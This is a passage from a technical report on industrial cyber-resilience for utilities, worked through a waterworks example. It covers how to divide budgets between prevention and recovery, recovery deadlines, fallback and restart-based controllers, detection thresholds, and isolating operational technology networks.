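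*Security evaluation of cyber networks under advanced persistent threats* (2017) uses a different method and also recommends an even split. In its simulations of networks facing persistent intruders, security was highest when the prevention and recovery budgets were about equal. The first row of the table is consistent with this result, but the second and third show why a plant should not adopt an even split as a general rule.

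*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) studies how detection affects the split between prevention and recovery. It calculates the loss for each machine as its value per unit of time, multiplied by the chance of compromise and the expected recovery time. This is the loss formula with D set to zero. The defender first allocates part of the budget to prevention, then sees imperfect alarms, and finally divides the rest among the machines that may need cleaning.

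They find that better detectors shift the best split towards prevention. Suppose an attacker has infected one of four computers. Without a detector, the repair crew has to work on all four. With an accurate one, the crew can go straight to the infected machine, so the owner can employ a smaller crew and spend the savings on prevention. Their numerical runs show the same pattern. They also show that alarms help most when the threat is unlikely but plausible, with a chance of compromise near 10 per cent.

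The proof is based on the direction of the defender's incentives, so it supports the direction of the shift better than its size. The model also treats machines as independent and leaves out attackers who adapt. It assumes that the defender knows the detector's error rates, but the operators of a plant that has seen few attacks can hardly know how many its detector would miss.

### Strength and flexibility

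In a real plant, a measure that helps with prevention can hinder recovery, and the reverse, so the owner cannot always buy the two separately, as assumed so far. *On the Definition of Cyber-Physical Resilience in Power Systems* (Arghandeh, von Meier and colleagues, 2015) describes robustness and resilience as two design philosophies, one focused on strength and the other on flexibility. It compares a robust grid to an oak that breaks in a storm, and a resilient grid to a reed that bends and survives.

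In their account, engineers build robustness into the structure, for example by strengthening poles or burying cables. Resilience comes more from operation, as when operators reroute power, cut off less important customers, or split the grid into parts that can run alone. They note that designers usually make a power system able to survive the loss of one or two components, and that it is generally vulnerable to larger losses.

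Arghandeh and colleagues also argue that making a network more robust against one set of disturbances makes it more fragile against another. For example, wind cannot bring down buried cables, but crews need longer to find and dig up a fault. *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience* (2018) describes the same trade-off as a fundamental property of feedback systems. However, it does not hold for every security measure. A tested spare controller speeds up recovery without weakening the one in use. *Resilience* (2026) more usefully treats robustness and adaptivity as two dimensions that a system can combine, although too much uncoordinated change can erode existing robustness.

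### Conflicts inside the plant

Strict authentication keeps intruders off the control screens, but it can lock out staff. If the pump-house screen checks passwords with a server on the office network, or sends a code to an operator's phone, nobody can log in when the server or phone is unavailable. The waterworks' recovery plan has half an hour to spare, so 40 minutes of failed logins would make the plan fail. A sensible compromise is an emergency account that exists only on the local machine and works only at the panel. Staff keep its password in a sealed envelope in the pump-house safe and change it after each use, and an alarm sounds whenever someone uses the account. A burglar could use the account, but this adds little risk because anyone who breaks into the pump house can already reach the switches.

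Locked firmware makes a controller harder to tamper with but also harder to replace in the field. A spare may hold an older version that cannot run the plant's program, and updating it may require access to the manufacturer's website. The owner can keep the lock and still replace the controller quickly by loading signed firmware and the current program onto the spare in advance, and by confirming that the spare can check the signature without the internet. Someone then has to update the spare after every approved change. Before swapping controllers, staff should measure the water level by hand. Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019) warn in *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* that an attacker can make sound equipment appear faulty, in which case replacing it will not help.

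Segmentation, which divides a network into zones with tightly controlled links, can prevent engineers from repairing stations remotely. Suppose a utility has ten small stations and each repair takes 20 minutes. One engineer working remotely could finish in 3 hours 20 minutes. If the engineer also has to drive 40 minutes to each station, the job takes ten hours, and two crews would need five. The utility can keep a repair link that stays physically disconnected until someone at the station switches it on for a limited time. But the link may be down in an emergency, or the attacker may control the other end, so the recovery target should assume two crews driving to the stations.

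Redundancy protects well against random faults but less well against attacks. If two controllers each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and fail independently, the chance that both fail that year is 0.01 per cent. If they share a flaw, an attacker who can disable one can probably disable both, so the second adds almost no protection. It also adds another device to patch and another possible way in. *Resilient Cyberphysical Systems and their Application Drivers* (Chaterji, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) describes the many small computers near a process as a source of spare capacity, but notes that they are hard to secure. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) adds that designers of complex networks may not see how one component's failure can bring down another.

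A backup of a different type avoids many of the main system's flaws, but staff have to learn to maintain both systems. A small waterworks may do better with a float switch that has no network connection and starts a pump when the water is low. A powered-off spare is another option, provided that staff fix the vulnerability the attacker used before connecting it.

Tight coupling allows one part of a system to compensate when another fails, but it also allows disturbances to spread. Suppose two districts each use 40 megawatts and each have a 50-megawatt power station. If one station fails while the districts are connected, the other can supply 50 of the 80 megawatts they need, leaving a shortfall of 30. If the districts are separate, one loses all 40 of its megawatts. But if the disturbance spreads through the connection and trips the second station, the connected districts lose all 80 megawatts,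 compared with 40 if they were separate.

The compromise is to run the districts together but build them so that they can separate quickly. Arghandeh and colleagues favour this kind of partitioning, in which one segment can collapse while the others survive. Their terminology is less clear, since they write that robustness requires stronger coupling, but their comparison table pairs robustness with loose coupling and resilience with tight coupling. An engineer should ask what each part needs from its neighbour, and how long it can run without it, rather than rely on these labels.

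*Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (Zhao, Rieger and Zhu, 2022) warns that one subsystem's response to an attack can make another perform worse. For example, a pumping station that speeds up to refill its own reservoir may lower the pressure at the next station. The control room can detect this conflict, but only while communications work. A local controller can react at once, but *Multi-Layer Cyber-Physical Security and Resilience for Smart Grid* (Zhu, 2018) notes that it may decide wrongly because its information is incomplete. A utility can let each station protect its own equipment while the control room allocates water among the stations, and set fixed limits on how much water a station may draw when it loses contact.

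Finally, automation leaves staff with little practice in manual operation. A PLC or an AI controller holds the level more steadily than a person would, so operators rarely touch the valves. But if the first restoration fails, the waterworks relies on hand-operated pumps that deliver 0.46 megalitres an hour. It can maintain the skill by running the station by hand for one shift a month, though with 12 operators taking turns, each would practise only once a year, which may be too little. The practice also uses some extra electricity and carries a risk of mistakes, so the PLC should stay ready to take over.

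### Measures that serve both aims

Many of the best investments help with both prevention and recovery. Network segmentation makes it harder for an intruder to reach a plant's pumps, and although it hinders remote repair, it also reduces how much staff have to rebuild. Suppose a plant has 40 devices on one network and engineers need half an hour to check and restore each. If an intruder could have reached all of them, the work takes 20 engineer-hours. If the devices are instead split into four zones of ten and the intruder stayed in one, it takes five.

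With an accurate equipment list, staff know both what to protect and what to rebuild. A known-good copy of the PLC program helps them spot tampering before an attack and undo it afterwards. Removing an unused remote connection gives attackers one less way in and staff one less thing to check. These measures lower both p and T. If an attack does no lasting damage, the expected loss is proportional to p × T, so cutting each by 30 per cent reduces the loss to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of its original value.

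Prevention can also keep the damage repairable, which is how Linkov and Kott link the two aims. It then lowers D as well as p in the formula.

### Solving both problems together

Control theorists have tried to calculate the two defences together. Zhu and Başar (2011), in *Robust and Resilient Control Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use two linked games. In the first, a controller must keep a physical process running well under the most damaging disturbance an imaginary opponent can choose. This is a standard way to design a robust controller, since one that can handle the worst disturbance can also handle milder ones. The game runs on a timescale of seconds.

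The second game is played over days, between an attacker and the administrator who defends the computers. Their choices determine how likely the system is to jump from its normal state to a post-attack state. How well the physical system performs in each state, which comes from the first game, determines how much the attacker and administrator stand to gain or lose. The likelihood of a jump in turn affects which controller is best in the first game. The designer therefore has to find a controller and a defence policy that are each the best response to the other.

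Zhu and Başar apply this to a generator. They set the rate of jumping to the post-attack state at 0.95 if an attacker strikes an undefended system, 0.1 if the attacker strikes a defended one, and 0.05 if nobody attacks. The penalty for operating after an attack is 72,075 in the model's abstract units, compared with 13,087 for a system that starts in its normal state. They conclude that the administrator should always defend and the attacker should not attack. In a simulation, the controller steadies the generator after a fault.

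The figures do not quite support the second half of that conclusion. The value of 13,087 matches an attack on a defended system; without an attack, the same equation gives about 9,518. More importantly for an owner with a budget, defence costs nothing in the example, so defending all the time is an easy choice. The example also has no way to return from the post-attack state to the normal one. Resilience in it means keeping a damaged system stable, and it is little help in deciding how much to spend on repair.

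Zhu and Başar (2015) named this approach "games-in-games" in *Game-theoretic Methods for Robustness, Security and Resilience of Cyber-physical Control Systems*. A later chapter by Zhu (2020), *Control Challenges for Resilient Control Systems*, gives an example of why the games should be studied together. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a cloud service, and a device then decides whether to trust the commands it receives from the service. The device should trust the service less if the attacker often controls it, and the attacker gains less from seizing the service if the device ignores suspicious commands.

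The chapter also covers recovery in more detail, in three stages. Before an attack, designers choose which events to prepare for and buy the necessary spares. During operation, the system switches to a prepared response if one of those events occurs. After an event that nobody prepared for, staff or software have to work out how to restore the system with whatever resources the designers provided. Zhu recommends starting with frequent and high-impact events, because preparing for everything costs too much.

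He illustrates the choice with a simulated network of mobile robots whose radio links an attacker can jam. The controller plans positions that would keep the network connected even if it lost a certain number of links. The network breaks apart if the designer assumes too weak an attacker, but suitable positions become hard to find if the designer assumes too strong a one. The controller therefore replans at every step and repairs any broken links.

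Zhu and Başar (2024) argue in *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness* that resilience poses design problems distinct from those of robustness and needs both preparation and automated response. A utility is unlikely to know an attacker's options and payoffs well enough to solve such games exactly. It can still work in the same order, first calculating how a post-attack state would affect the physical process and then deciding how much to spend on avoiding that state or leaving it quickly.

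### Does planning for recovery excuse neglect?

A manager who knows that the backups work may put off patching the controllers. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC, 2018) lists as a possible drawback of resilience that it may not discourage inappropriate risk-taking. The council doesn't measure how often this happens, but the loss formula shows that better recovery reduces the incentive to invest in prevention. Once an owner has halved T, halving p saves $0.5 million instead of $1 million.

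Spending less on prevention for that reason is sensible if the owner has counted all the costs, but owners often haven't, because customers bear most of them. Suppose the example waterworks sells water at $2 a cubic metre. A complete stop in supply costs it $2,000 an hour in sales, while the harm to the town might be $0.2 million an hour. With the same p and T as before, the utility's expected loss would be $20,000 a year, compared with $2 million for the town. The utility would then spend too little on both prevention and recovery, and could use a recovery plan that exists only on paper to excuse the underspending.

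Quick recovery can also hide an unfixed vulnerability. If a plant shortens each outage from 100 hours to 20 but does not fix the vulnerability, five successful attacks still add up to 100 hours without service. The formula omits the later outages when p covers only the first attack.

The reply to the objection is that prevention cannot be complete, and Zhu adds that pursuing perfect security can make a control system harder to use. Faster attackers, including those who use AI, strengthen this argument. The model by Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues shows how. They set the chance of compromise at Y / (Y + X), where Y is the attacker's effort and X the defender's spending on prevention. For a single machine with a budget of 10 units and invented values for the rest, the best split changes as follows:

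| Attacker's effort | Prevention | Recovery | Chance of compromise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 54% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 79% |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

As the attacker's effort grows, each unit of prevention achieves less, and money moves to recovery. (The calculation assumes that recovery takes 1 + 10/R units of time, where R is the recovery budget.)

The last row reflects the model's limits as much as it offers a recommendation. The model treats attacks as a contest of effort, but taking a controller off the internet can defeat a whole class of attacks however many attempts the attacker makes. The model also leaves out lasting damage, which would shift spending back towards prevention. *Robust and scalable game theoretic security investment methods* (2023) found that, in simulated power grids, a reliable defence was feasible unless the operator's resources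 were severely limited compared with the attacker's.

By contrast, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a model in which the defender should put the whole budget into prevention once the attacker's capability passes a certain threshold. That model concerns finance and weighs prevention against detection, which can make extreme losses worse in that setting. It therefore gives a waterworks no reason to drop its backups. Still, the disagreement shows that stronger attackers alone do not determine how to divide the budget. The division depends on whether additional spending on prevention still stops attacks, and on what happens when an attack succeeds.

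The objection is right about owners who treat a recovery plan as a substitute for basic protection. A regulator or board can guard against this by requiring minimum protections regardless of the recovery plan, such as keeping controllers off the internet and protecting equipment that the plant could not replace in time. Beyond that minimum, the owner can shift effort between prevention and recovery, but should claim a shorter T only after staff have achieved it in a test.

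## Holding the process safe in the first seconds and minutes

The waterworks' nine-hour recovery plan depends on the pumps running again once staff restore their controller. An attack can make the pumps unusable in under a minute. Suppose treated water flows at 1 megalitre an hour into a small tank in the pump house, and the pumps lift it from there to the reservoir. An attacker stops the pumps and freezes the tank's level reading at 2.0 metres. Because the reading looks normal, the PLC leaves the inlet valve open. The tank overflows and floods the motors, and the utility waits weeks for new ones.

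Staff are unlikely to work out what is happening in time. Cardenas's submission to a US government consultation, *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, points out that human analysts can take hours or days to respond to an incident, while a chemical reactor under attack may explode before anyone understands the alarm. He argues that plants need automatic recovery for the first moments and a slower plan for what follows.

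Automatic recovery is possible because physical equipment has inertia. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues note in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning* that machinery responds over milliseconds or seconds, and a large tanker takes minutes to turn, while a controller usually cycles ten to a hundred times faster than its machinery moves. They conclude that designers should aim for a stable physical process rather than a controller that never fails. A controller can crash harmlessly if it restarts before the process has changed much. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015) propose a similar goal, "bounded-time recovery", in *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* for systems that can tolerate a short outage in an emergency.

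### Calculating the deadline

The tank has a floor area of about 14 square metres, so with the pumps off its level rises by 0.02 metres a second. From 2.0 metres, it reaches its 3.0-metre limit in (3.0 − 2.0) / 0.02 = 50 seconds.

The inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close. If the rise slows evenly during that time, it averages 0.01 metres a second and adds 0.1 metres to the level. The valve must therefore start closing by the time the level reaches 2.9 metres, 45 seconds after the attack begins, which is the recovery deadline. If detection takes 20 seconds, 25 remain for everything else. A command at 48 seconds would come before the overflow but would not prevent it, because the level would already be 2.96 metres.

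The same reasoning gives a rule for any level h and rate of rise v:

h + 5v ≤ 3.0

As long as the water is below 2.9 metres, closing the valve at once will prevent an overflow. Engineers call such states recoverable. If the water rises twice as fast, the valve must start closing at 2.8 metres instead.

Nobody knows h and v exactly. If the last good reading could be wrong by 0.05 metres and the rate by a tenth, the owner has to plan for a level that starts at 2.05 metres and rises by 0.022 metres a second. The deadline then falls from 45 seconds to 38, which leaves only 18 seconds after detection.

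### From alarm to normal operation

*Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents the most complete design of this kind. The design deals with attacks on sensor readings and begins when a detector raises an alarm. At the tank, the detector could be an anomaly detector that predicts the level from the inlet flow and the pump current.

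An attack begins some time before the alarm, so the latest sensor readings may be false. If the longest expected detection delay is 20 seconds, for example, the system discards every reading from the last 20 seconds and uses an older one as a trusted starting point. *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2018) developed this approach. Some of the recent data may still be usable. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) adds a step that identifies which sensors the attack has affected, so the controller can keep using the others.

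Next, the system estimates the true state. It starts from the trusted reading of 2.0 metres and adds 20 seconds of inflow, which gives 2.4 metres. For a general linear process, it repeats the step x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where x is the state, u is the command, and A and B describe the physics. If each step may be wrong by up to ε, Zhang and colleagues show that the error after N steps is at most

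ε × (1 + |A| + |A|² + … + |A|ᴺ⁻¹)

For the tank, A is 1. A 10% uncertainty in the rate makes ε 0.002 metres per one-second step, which adds up to 0.04 metres after 20 steps. With the 0.05-metre uncertainty in the starting level, the true level lies between 2.31 and 2.49 metres. In a process that amplified errors by 10% at every step, the 0.04 metres would instead be 0.11 metres. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on such predictions only for short recoveries.

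Healthy sensors can improve the estimate. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 30 papers, describes a method that can reconstruct the state of a linear system as long as attackers have corrupted fewer than half of its sensors, though the calculation becomes demanding near that limit. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids most of this computation by calculating a safe command directly from past readings and commands. It was faster in numerical tests, but its commands are more cautious than necessary. Spare sensors, like spare controllers, can share a flaw, as Mertoguno and colleagues warn, so a float and a pressure gauge would protect the tank better than two pressure gauges.

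The system then calculates the deadline. Zhang and colleagues use reachability analysis, which works out every state the process could be in after one step, two steps and so on. The deadline is the last step before any of those states is unsafe. If the process is already at the edge of the safe region, there is no time left and the method fails.

Closing one valve makes the tank safe, but other processes need a sequence of commands that avoids danger on the way. Zhang and colleagues find one with linear programming, a fast, standard method for solving problems with many linear constraints. To allow for errors in the model, they plan with a range narrower than the real safe range. In one simulation, a motor was meant to turn at 4 radians a second, and an attacker added 5 to its speed reading. The motor was safe between 0 and 10, but the planner used 1 to 9. It also aimed for a final speed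 between 3.7 and 4.3, although 3.5 to 4.5 was acceptable. The motor reached its target without leaving the safe range.

The process must also be able to stay in its final state, because repairs may take much longer than the recovery. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) adds, in a formal model, the security condition that the route to safety must not expose the system to further interference. The tank's owner could meet this condition with a spring-closed valve that stays shut until someone resets it by hand.

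Handing back control is the least developed step. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) leaves detecting the end of an attack to future work. CySER's *Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks* (2025), a set of seminar slides, raises the question of how to keep a system safe and stable if its context changes during recovery. Utility staff can do this step manually by measuring the tank with a dipstick, reloading the PLC, and comparing its readings with their own for several minutes before they reset the valve.

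### Fallback controllers and restarts

In the Simplex architecture, one of the simplest designs, a complex controller runs the process in normal conditions, and a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify separately takes over when the main one cannot be trusted. The switch has to happen while the process is still recoverable, which for the tank means before h + 5v reaches 3.0. For larger linear systems, engineers look for a matrix P such that the fallback controller always reduces the quantity xᵀPx, so a process that starts where that quantity is below 1 stays there.

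The main controller can be as complicated as the owner likes, so the design is also attractive for AI components. But the version Lu and colleagues describe assumes the sensors are accurate. If the switch relied on the frozen reading of 2.0 metres, it would never hand control to the fallback. A fallback controller for the tank therefore needs its own level sensor.

Restarting removes an intruder's software from a controller without anyone having to detect it. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller that does this repeatedly. After each restart, it loads clean software from read-only memory and keeps its network connections off. While a safety controller steadies the process, another program calculates how long an attacker with full control would need to cause damage. The program schedules the next restart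 early enough for the safety controller to recover the process afterwards, then turns the network connections back on. A separate hardware timer triggers the restart, and the controller can set that timer only once per cycle, so an intruder cannot postpone it.

Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a real laboratory helicopter with two motors and on a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30°C. The helicopter could go at most 1.23 seconds between restarts, while the warehouse could go up to 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters. The main controller was available 64.3 per cent of the time on the helicopter and 99.9 per cent in the warehouse. (The second figure looks slightly high, since a 10-second reboot every 6,235 seconds gives 99.8 per cent.)

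They then attacked both systems. On the helicopter, they killed the main controller, fed it false readings, and finally turned off the fans as soon as each restart ended. The helicopter never hit the surface below, though it made no progress along its path under the last attack. In the warehouse simulation, the attacker ran both heaters while it was 45°C outside, and the controller restarted before the room passed 30°C.

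These results suggest that restarts suit slow processes. If the tank's PLC takes 15 seconds to reboot, it must restart after every 30 seconds of work to meet the 45-second deadline, so it is available at most two-thirds of the time. A controller that manages only the reservoir could restart once an hour and be unavailable 0.4 per cent of the time.

A restart does not fix the vulnerability the intruder used. Abdi and colleagues vary the order of the controller's tasks and its use of memory after each restart to make the same attack harder to repeat. They also give an example in which restarting at fixed intervals makes matters worse, because many attacks succeed soon after start-up and each restart exposes the system to that period again.

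Other designs restart a controller only after it crashes. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) models both kinds, and describes the controller in crash-triggered designs as corrupted until it crashes. This is a weakness, because an intruder who keeps the controller running can stay in it.

BFT++, a design that Mertoguno and colleagues describe, makes a crash more likely. It runs several copies of the controller with their code arranged differently, so an input that takes over one copy will probably crash another. A protected copy receives every input after a short delay. When another copy crashes, the system deletes the waiting inputs before they reach the protected one, then restores the rest. The timing has to satisfy

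T(crash) ≤ D × T(scan) ≤ T(tolerated) − T(restore)

where D is the number of control cycles by which the inputs are delayed. Suppose a bad input causes a crash within 0.3 seconds, a cycle takes 0.1 seconds, the process can go 5 seconds without control, and restoring a copy takes 2 seconds. The delay must then be between 3 and 30 cycles. BFT++ withstood a hacking contest sponsored by the US Navy, according to Mertoguno and colleagues.

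They also describe YOLO ("You Only Live Once"), which restarts a single controller at regular intervals. It costs less because it needs no extra copies, but its protection is less certain. Its developers demonstrated it on an engine control unit and a drone controller, among other devices. In *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Li, Wang and Zhang object to crashing a controller at all when a late command could be catastrophic. Their system, Gecko, instead restores the program's execution after an attack.

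### Recovery controllers in simulation

Restarting cannot correct a sensor that gives false readings, so recovering from an attack on a sensor requires a controller that can work without it. Zhang and colleagues tested such a controller on five simulated systems: a turning vehicle, an electrical circuit, a motor, an aircraft's pitch and a quadrotor drone. They altered, delayed or replayed the sensor data, and compared the results with their controller, with an earlier method by Kong and colleagues, and with no recovery. The earlier method replaces the false readings with estimates but keeps the original controller, so it cannot guarantee recovery by a deadline.

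Later work has improved parts of the design. In *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues changed how the controller scores possible commands to make the return to safety smoother. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) extended the use of stored data to nonlinear systems with several layers of control. The 2022 study of barrier functions, also in simulation, handled an attack on a drone's motor differently. Its controller prioritises performance while the drone is far from danger and gives safety more weight as the drone approaches a limit.

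Lu and colleagues describe a recovery controller for power grids that reduces overloads by adjusting generation and cutting off some customers. In a simulated grid with 30 connection points, the controller kept the current on an attacked line within its limit when it had a correct map of the grid. It failed when the map identified the wrong line as compromised. A second version, which learned the grid's behaviour from earlier data, succeeded despite the wrong map because the learned model corrected the error.

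### Learned recovery policies

A learned policy can also choose the recovery commands itself. Mertoguno and colleagues describe one that researchers trained by trial and error on a simulated drone, replacing sensor values or motor signals with random numbers to imitate attacks. The policy runs constantly alongside the normal controller, making little or no adjustment in ordinary flight and larger ones when something goes wrong, so it needs no separate detector. The researchers then transferred it to real drones, where it recovered from sensor and actuator faults. Tests on real drones are stronger evidence than simulation alone, but random numbers poorly imitate an attacker who chooses false values carefully.

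Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested learned recovery on an industrial robot that people teach to sort objects. He ran four experiments on the real robot and more than 800 simulated ones for each type of policy. The learned policies shortened recovery, but the extra computing raised carbon emissions. The disruptions were changes such as darkness rather than attacks on a control loop, so the results provide little evidence of how well learned recovery would work on a pump under attack.

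Mertoguno and colleagues argue that machine learning suits tasks in which only average performance matters and occasional mistakes do little harm. Forecasting tomorrow's water demand may be such a task, but deciding whether to close the tank's valve is not, because one mistake can flood the motors. Inertia helps only if the mistake is brief. Where single errors matter, Mertoguno and colleagues want a separate mechanism to catch the model's mistakes.

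They also warn that nobody can be sure a model's training covered every situation the plant will meet. Engineers can cover more of them by generating training data from well-tested physical equations. But a system that generates its own training examples without physical constraints may learn from situations that could never occur, and Mertoguno and colleagues consider deploying such a system potentially dangerous. A simple check could reject any estimate in which the water in the tank rises faster than the inlet pipe can supply it.

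The designs differ most in what they have to trust:

| Design | Copes with a false sensor? | Copes with a hijacked controller? | Has to trust | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex fallback | Only with a separate sensor | Yes | Sensor, switch and fallback | Laboratory helicopter, combined with restarts |
| Recovery controller using stored data | Yes | Not by itself | Stored data and physical model | Simulation |
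| Periodic restart | Only if software altered the reading | Yes | Sensors, timer and read-only software | Laboratory helicopter |
| Learned policy | Yes, for random faults | Not if it shares the hijacked computer | Training and its own computer | Real drones |

None of these experiments took place in a working power station or waterworks. The helicopter and drone tests show that the timing can work on real hardware, and both machines move faster than most plant equipment. The tests do not show how the designs would perform with worn valves, old controllers or incomplete wiring records. An owner should test a design on the plant's own equipment before relying on its deadline.

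### Choosing the detection threshold

A detector needs a threshold for how far a reading may differ from the prediction before the system responds. A low threshold catches attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. A detector that checks once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million causes about 32 needless switchovers. If staff need 15 minutes to check the tank after each one, the station loses eight hours a year. A plant with 100 such detectors would have nearly nine false alarms a day, and its operators would probably turn the detectors off.

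Suppose the tank's prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 metres. While the reading is frozen, the gap between it and the prediction grows by 0.02 metres a second, so each threshold corresponds to a detection time:

| Threshold (metres) | Time to detect the frozen reading (seconds) | False alarms |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.24 | 12 | One every 6 minutes |
| 0.39 | 20 | 32 a year |
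| 0.44 | 22 | 1 a year |

Waiting two seconds longer reduces false alarms from 32 a year to one, which is worthwhile when 25 seconds remain. Reducing detection time to 12 seconds would make the system unusable. However, real errors rarely follow a bell curve that far from the average, because pumps start suddenly and sensors get dirty. The owner should therefore run the detector on months of the plant's data, without letting it move the valve, and count the false alarms.

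The right threshold also depends on how close the process is to danger. If the tank is at 2.6 metres when the attack begins, the valve must start closing within 15 seconds, so a detector that takes 20 seconds is too slow. The owner can keep the normal level below 2.5 metres or use a lower threshold when the tank is fuller.

False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. At 0.24 metres the system could compare the reading with a second sensor, and at 0.39 metres it could close the valve. A policy that runs all the time, like the one on the drones, avoids the switch. But Mertoguno and colleagues note that controllers designed only to tolerate faults cannot identify which part has failed, and staff will need to know that to make the repair.

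### Where automatic recovery fails

All these designs need a safe state to aim for, and there may not be one. Cardenas warns that current methods fail if designers have not specified safe areas in advance, or if those areas are no longer safe when the attack comes. He suggests that AI could look for new ones, such as a roof where a drone can land. At the waterworks, closing the inlet valve protects the pump house, but water then backs up into the treatment basin. If the basin has room for another 250 cubic metres, it fills in 15 minutes. The owner needs a second measure ready by then, such as a safe overflow channel or a valve that staff can use to slow the treatment works. In winter, shutting down a heating network completely may protect the boilers but endanger customers.

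A wrong physical model can also make the deadline wrong. Suppose the attacker opens a second inlet that the model omits, and the water rises by 0.04 metres a second. After 20 seconds the real level is 2.8 metres and the valve has to start closing immediately, but the model still gives a level of 2.4 metres and 25 seconds to spare. *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that earlier methods also overlooked random disturbances with no upper limit, which can make a planned recovery impossible or invalid. Wider margins help, but they bring the deadline forward.

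Attackers may also target the recovery system. Lu and colleagues found that all the research they surveyed assumed the recovery module was perfectly safe. If engineers program the tank's PLC and its fallback from the same laptop, an attacker who controls the laptop can alter both. The fallback should have its own hardware and no network connection. Its software should also be locked except when staff have put the station in maintenance mode, as Mertoguno and colleagues recommend for controllers in general.

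An attacker can also trigger the fallback on purpose. Each false alarm at the tank closes the valve and interrupts the flow of water, so repeated false alarms can stop the service without damaging anything. Similarly, a repeated malicious input could keep BFT++ controllers in recovery, so its designers added filters that block an input once it has caused a crash. The tank's owner could switch the station to manual operation after a second alarm instead of resetting the automatic system each time.

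Slow attacks are the hardest to handle, because they can stay below the threshold. Suppose the detector starts each prediction from the reading 20 seconds earlier. The attacker leaves one pump running, so the water rises by 0.015 metres a second instead of 0.02. Over 20 seconds the gap reaches only 0.30 metres, less than the threshold of 0.39, so no alarm sounds. The tank still overflows after 67 seconds. The stored data don't help either, because after 20 seconds the system starts treating the frozen readings as reliable. *Stealthy Sensor Attack Detection and Real-Time Performance Recovery for Resilient CPS* describes a more sophisticated attack that makes a process unstable without triggering conventional detectors. It offers a detector designed for that attack, but other stealthy attacks might still evade it.

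A mechanical float switch works better for the tank. If it cuts power to a spring-closed inlet valve at 2.75 metres, the water stops at 2.85 metres, or at 2.95 if it is rising twice as fast as expected. The switch needs no stored data, model or detection threshold, and an attacker cannot reach it through the network. It can still stick, so staff have to lift the float regularly and check that the valve closes. It protects only against overflow, so a second switch near the bottom of the tank has to stop the pumps before they run dry.

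## Isolating the plant and running it without outside systems

The float switch keeps the pump house dry, but the attacker can still send commands. If staff reload the PLC while the attacker's connection is open, the attacker can alter it again. The waterworks' recovery plan therefore gives staff an hour after detection to decide on isolation and carry it out.

The July 2026 guide that ASD published with CISA, the FBI and other partners sets out a six-step procedure. The owner identifies the vital systems, identifies the critical customers, and groups equipment by importance and exposure. The owner then maps every connection to the vital systems, builds points where staff can cut them, and writes and tests a plan for doing so. An owner who has set a recovery target has already done the first two steps.

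### Separation comes first

Physical separation means the vital OT has its own equipment and shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the OT and keep operating. ASD treats them as distinct because a plant can have physically separate OT and still be unable to operate once it is disconnected.

Suppose the waterworks' office computers and pump controllers share one network switch, and software settings keep their traffic apart. If staff turn off the switch to stop an intruder, the controllers lose their network too. The owner then buys a second switch, so that each network has its own, and joins the two with a single cable that anyone can unplug. But if the pump-house screen checks passwords with a server in the office, operators can't log in once the cable is unplugged, so the plant still cannot run in isolation.

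ASD considers software divisions of a shared network "minimally effective" and accepts them only as an interim measure. An intruder who controls the switches can undo such a division remotely, whereas reconnecting an unplugged cable requires someone on site.

Separation is harder for a utility with stations spread over a wide area. It can reserve its own fibres in a cable, but many utilities rent lines from a telephone company. ASD advises them to treat those lines as potentially hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device rather than rely on the OT equipment's built-in encryption. Encryption protects the messages but does not keep the line working, so each pumping station must still be able to control its own water level when it loses contact with the others.

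In *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), WaterISAC notes that many utilities cannot physically isolate every site. ASD advises these operators to strengthen the boundary around their OT and be able to rebuild it quickly.

### Finding what the plant depends on

The map has to include links to office systems, the internet, cloud services and other utilities, as well as vendors' remote access. Vendors may also have a separate emergency connection, which is easy to forget because it is rarely used. For each link, staff record who owns it, what information passes through it, how long the plant can run without it, and whom to call before cutting it.

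A list of cables will not show every dependency. The table gives six that can stop an isolated plant.

| Dependency | What can happen after the cut | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Operators cannot open the control screens | Login server inside the OT network, with emergency accounts on each machine |
| Name lookup | SCADA cannot reach PLCs that it addresses by name | Local lookup service or fixed addresses |
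| Time signals | Clocks drift apart and event records fall out of order | One clock in the plant that all equipment follows |
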